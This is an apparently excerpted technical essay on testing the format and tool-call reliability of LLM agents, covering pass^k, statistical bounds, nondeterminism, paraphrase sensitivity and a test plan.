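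Multiplying the success rates on individual fields can still predict well how often a model gets all of them right. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had ten models assess clinical trials for risk of bias by answering 22 linked questions. For ten of these, a model must answer "not applicable" exactly when its earlier answers make the question irrelevant. JSON validators rarely cover cross-field rules of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rule on 98.88 percent of individual questions. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten right in 89.4 percent of assessments, and it did so in 89.0 percent. For Qwen3 32B, the prediction was 11.9 percent and the result was 8.8 percent.

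### What a clean test proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test fails to rule out with 95 percent confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In the Kimi K2 test, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.23 percent per call, at which only about 31 percent of 500-call runs would be free of failures. The service's constrained decoding is a good reason to expect a much lower rate, but 1,286 calls are too few to confirm it.

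To show that at least 90 percent of 200-call runs are free of format failures, a developer needs about 5,700 calls without a format failure. For 99 percent, the number is about 60,000. The developer can instead test whole runs, and 29 runs without a failure are enough for the 90 percent target. This takes 5,800 calls, nearly the same number, but calls within a run don't have to be independent. The runs only have to be independent of each other and typical of real use.

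### Four measures of reliability

| Measure | Question it answers | Verma's result |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt validity | How often does the model follow the format without help? | 75.7% |
| Validity after retries | How often does a step end with a valid reply? | 99.1% |
| Run completion | How often do all the steps of a run succeed? | 97.4% |
| pass^k | How often do all of $k$ runs of the same task succeed? | not measured |

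The first three figures come from the same experiment. The 99.1 percent is calculated from Verma's totals of 2,871 valid replies for 2,896 steps. A team choosing a model or a prompt should look at the first figure, because retries hide the differences between the options. Users mostly notice the third, and the number of attempts per completed run measures the work required to achieve it.

Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k runs, matters when an agent repeats a task every day. Two agents can both succeed in 90 percent of runs and still have very different pass^k scores. If one always fails on a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest, its pass^10 is 90 percent. If the other has an independent 10 percent chance of failing on each run of any task, its pass^10 is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. The first agent's owner can find the bad tasks and route them elsewhere,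 but the second agent's owner cannot, because every task is equally likely to fail.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. As $k$ increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is nearly useless for an agent that sends emails, because failed attempts can't be discarded once their emails have been sent.

With $n$ recorded runs of a task, of which $c$ succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose $k$ successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$ runs:

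$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^2 of 28/45, or 62 percent. The average over all tasks is the agent's score.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeated runs with reworded instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents call tools with JSON arguments, and a program checks the final state, such as whether a flight is booked in the right name. The score therefore covers every kind of failure, not only broken formats.

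Each task had three levels of rewording, from the original text to a version with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections. Tools either worked normally or failed in about 15 to 20 percent of calls, with timeouts, rate limits, partial responses or changed response formats. Gupta ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each in a plain ReAct loop and in a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures. With two runs per combination, this came to 960 runs, and another 320 tested the types of fault separately.

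For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9 percent with the original instructions to 88.1 percent with the heaviest rewording. The plain loop succeeded slightly more often than Reflexion, at 97.5 versus 96.3 percent on the original instructions and 90.0 versus 86.3 percent on the reworded ones. Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but under the stated design these gaps amount to one run in 80 and three runs in 80. The plain loop also recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that chance could easily produce.

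The results by domain, for the plain loop with working tools, include pass^2:

| Domain | Single-run success | pass^2 | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 100% | 100% | 2.1 |
| Customer support | 91.7% | 83.3% | 4.8 |
| Travel | 87.5% | 75.0% | 5.4 |
| Online shopping | 87.5% | 75.0% | 4.6 |

A single-run success rate of 87.5 percent and a pass^2 of 75 percent imply that the two runs in a pair never both failed. The failures look random, and a second attempt would have succeeded each time. However, five tasks per domain can't produce a rate of 87.5 percent under the design that Gupta describes, so the table must come from another sample. The paper also gives the same two losses, 7.5 and 10.0 points, for rewording and for tool faults, which may be a copying error. The design is worth reusing, but the numbers come from two old models and are too unreliable to plan with.

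Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach on a larger scale in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran every task five times with paraphrased instructions, on a benchmark for general assistants and another for customer service, and also injected faults. Their summary of the work, *New Paper*, reports that reliability improved only modestly over 18 months, while accuracy improved substantially. A rising benchmark score is therefore a poor reason to stop running repeated tests on an agent.

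### Different output at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different replies, because the model's token probabilities can change slightly between requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

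A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a server splits these sums into blocks. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Other users' traffic can therefore change the result slightly. If an opening brace and "Sure" are almost equally likely to come first, that slight change decides which one does, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

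In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that nearly all language model services can give different outputs for identical requests mainly because their load, and with it the batch size, varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel GPU operations finish. The company rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order for any batch size. In a test summarised in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (zhu-weijie, 2025), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with the standard routines and a single output with the new ones.

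*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that, like batch size, the number of GPUs a model is split across can change its greedy output.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) got identical answers from two runs that processed 200 items one at a time. When they repeated larger tests in batches, up to 7 percent of the answers changed in three multiple-choice tests, and 49 percent changed in a test with numeric answers about tables. Their main measure, the range over which the accuracy gap between two models varies with the wording of the questions, changed by less than 4 points for every pair. A summary figure can be stable even when many individual replies change, and a developer who reruns one failed request may not reproduce the failure.

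People who run their own servers can use the new routines to make a fault repeatable, which helps with debugging but doesn't make the format more reliable, since broken replies become repeatable too. Customers of closed models have less control. Verma found that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models reject the temperature parameter.

### Same request, different wording

Rewording a request can disrupt the output format far more than batching does. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models 150 queries and five variants of each, all at temperature zero. For queries that asked for a bare label or a single choice, about 78 percent of the replies to the variants fell outside the permitted answers, and these were often conversational prose. Task type predicted these failures better than model choice did.

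Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, separated the effect of wording from chance by running each wording three times. Eight open-weight models had to classify 4,000 news items and return a JSON object with a label, a quotation and three key terms. All four prompts stated the same task and the same rules. These are the shares of replies that contained a readable object, for half of the models:

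| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

The second paraphrase made Llama's output format unreliable, left Qwen's intact and more than doubled Olmo's rate of correctly formatted output, so no wording was best for all three models. Llama and Qwen mostly chose the same labels under every wording, often more than 90 percent of the time, so they could still do the task even when they stopped writing the object. Truncation may have caused part of the drop, since the limit was 150 tokens and a wordy introduction could have used them up.

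The table also overstates the models' reliability, because it counts replies with text around the object. When the reply had to contain only the object, no model passed more than 15.4 percent of the time with any wording.

In agents, wording can also affect whether the model makes a tool call at all. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Qwen3-8B for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, it called the right tool and answered correctly under four of five wordings. Under the fifth, it counted in prose until it ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. For their questions about molecules, the accuracy gap between two models typically varied by 17 points across wordings when the models wrote tool calls as plain text, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. They detected no extra sensitivity to wording on these questions when three model families used their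 native tool-calling format.

Liu and Chu (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, they found that prompts with the same meaning start close together in the model's internal representation and move apart from layer to layer. The template around a question typically affected the logits more than the question itself. That would fit cases where the output format breaks but the label is preserved, although their models are much smaller than the ones most agents use.

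### Failures that need a long history

Benchmarks for tool calls often test one request and one reply. By an agent's 150th call, its prompt contains source code, error messages and its own earlier calls, all of which may affect the model's output. The invented fields Ronacher found in calls to Pi's edit tool never appeared when he sent a single fresh request, but they made about a fifth of the calls invalid when he continued a long session.

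Suppose the failure rate is 0.1 percent for the first 100 calls of a run and 2 percent for the next 100. A test with fresh prompts would measure 0.1 percent, which implies that 82 percent of 200-call runs finish without a failure. The real figure would be 12 percent. Testing more fresh prompts would not correct the estimate, because they all sample the early part of the run.

Repeated runs also take different paths. Across 3,000 runs, *Behavioral Consistency in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found an average of 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences in every ten runs with identical input. Each sequence leaves a different history, so one recorded session covers only some of the prompts a task can produce. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) accordingly treats consistent success on tasks of different lengths as a separate property from success on a single attempt.

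Replaying saved sessions takes less compute than running whole tasks again. The harness cuts a saved session just before a tool call and samples the next reply 20 or 50 times. Repeating this at several points shows whether the failure rate rises as the session gets longer. Replay can't show what happens after a new mistake, so some complete runs are still necessary.

### When the model or the interface changes

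*The model that wouldn't be forced* (Cockayne, November 2026) described a change that broke working code. A library for Claude obtained JSON by forcing the model to call a tool named `submit_response`. The tool never ran and existed only so that the answer would arrive as arguments matching a schema.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 no longer accept requests that force the model to call a particular tool (type "tool") or at least one tool of any kind (type "any"). The interface rejects these requests before the model generates any text, returning a status 400 error with the message that the types "are not supported for this model". Opus 5 and Fable 5 still accept them.

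According to Cockayne, Anthropic's migration guide offers a replacement for each use of the old setting. To steer the model towards a real tool, developers can set the tool choice to `auto` and name the tool in the prompt. They can add strict mode to get valid arguments. If the forced call served only to produce JSON, they can use structured outputs instead. None of these replacements forces a call to a real tool, so a harness that relied on a forced call now has to check that the model made the call.

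Cockayne first considered `auto`, which had called the tool in both trials. By the formula above, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 percent. Cockayne chose structured outputs instead, so that the reply would match the schema "because the API constrained it, not because the model chose to comply". The new code worked with all the models Cockayne tested, including the older ones.

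Retries can hide a partial rise in failures for months, whereas an error on every request is easy to notice. Such a rise occurs when a model starts putting some of its objects in code fences, as Claude Sonnet 5 did where Sonnet 4.6 had not. Pinning a version helps where the provider allows it. In Verma's study, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two GPT-4o models resolved to dated versions. The other six returned just the name in the request, which the provider can later point to a different model.

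The validator can also change. Verma did not record which version of Pydantic the experiment used, but saved every raw reply. Revalidating all 4,396 replies with a known version reproduced every original verdict, which ruled out the library as a source of error.

### Replies that drop out of the data

If researchers exclude replies that don't parse, the score describes only the cases in which the format worked. This can bias the score unless format failures are random, and long or difficult cases may well produce more of them. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment on shared memory, exclusion removed a whole model.

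The risk-of-bias benchmark by Huang and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. Their software retried malformed replies and calculated scores only from the assessments that eventually parsed, which ranged from 554 to all 626, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest parsed assessments but the best result, with 45.13 percent of its assessments consistent from start to finish.

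If $v$ is the share of cases that parsed and $s$ is the score among them, the score over all cases lies between $sv$ and $sv + (1 - v)$. It is $sv$ if every unparsed case counts as a failure, and $sv + (1 - v)$ if every one counts as a success.

| Model | Parsed | Published score | All missing cases fail | All missing cases succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 45.1% | 39.9% | 51.4% |
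| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 38.4% | 38.3% | 38.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro still leads, but its lead could be as small as 1.4 points instead of 6.7. The 39.9 percent is the relevant figure for a user who needs a complete assessment from software. Huang and colleagues are right that the exclusions don't explain the worst scores. All 626 of Llama 3.3 70B's assessments parsed, and none was fully consistent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski follow the opposite convention and count every unparsed answer as wrong. This keeps all the cases in the data but doesn't separate formatting errors from lack of knowledge, so a correct answer that fails to parse because the model added a code fence is scored as wrong. Publishing the number of unparsed replies and the score under both rules fixes this.

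### A test plan

A developer whose coding agent makes about 200 calls per run might want at least 90 percent of those runs to finish without an unrecovered format failure.

1. Set the sample size before testing. As calculated above, 29 independent runs without a failure support the target with 95 percent confidence. If the developer wants to allow one failed run, the number rises to 46. A failed run should not lead to "just a few more" until the result looks good, because that invalidates the calculation.

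2. Draw the tasks from real transcripts, including the longest ones, and use the production server, template, parser and streaming setting. Users phrase requests in many ways, so each task needs several wordings. Some tasks should require no tool, and some should involve files that contain the format's own delimiters. Replays at different depths can supplement the complete runs.

3. Save each raw reply before the parser or any repair touches it, along with the stop reason, the model name that the provider returned and the software versions. Every request stays in the count, including timeouts, refusals and empty replies.

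4. Report first-attempt validity, validity after retries, run completion and the number of attempts per completed run. Repeating a smaller set of tasks five or ten times gives pass^k. Failures need a breakdown by type and by model, and the developer should check fenced objects for further errors inside, since a total can stay the same while one fault replaces another.

5. Calculate intervals by task or session, not by call. A clustered bootstrap draws whole tasks at random, with replacement and with all their calls, and recalculates the rate a few thousand times. Verma did this by question. For GPT-4o mini's failure rate of 13.6 percent, the interval was 8.0 to 19.7 percent, while treating the attempts as independent would give about 9.3 to 18.0. The method breaks down when there are no failures, because every resample then gives zero. In that case the developer can apply the $3/n$ rule to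 the number of independent sessions, which bounds the share of sessions with a failure.

6. Run the test again after any change to the model, provider, serving software, chat template, schema, tools or prompt. A few dozen requests will expose a rejected setting or a parser that finds no calls. Smaller changes take far more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5 to 1 percent, the developer needs about 4,700 independent calls for each version, and more if failures cluster. Most teams won't repeat that for every update, so they should also track first-attempt failures by type in production, where an agent with 200 calls per run reaches 4,700 calls in 24 runs.
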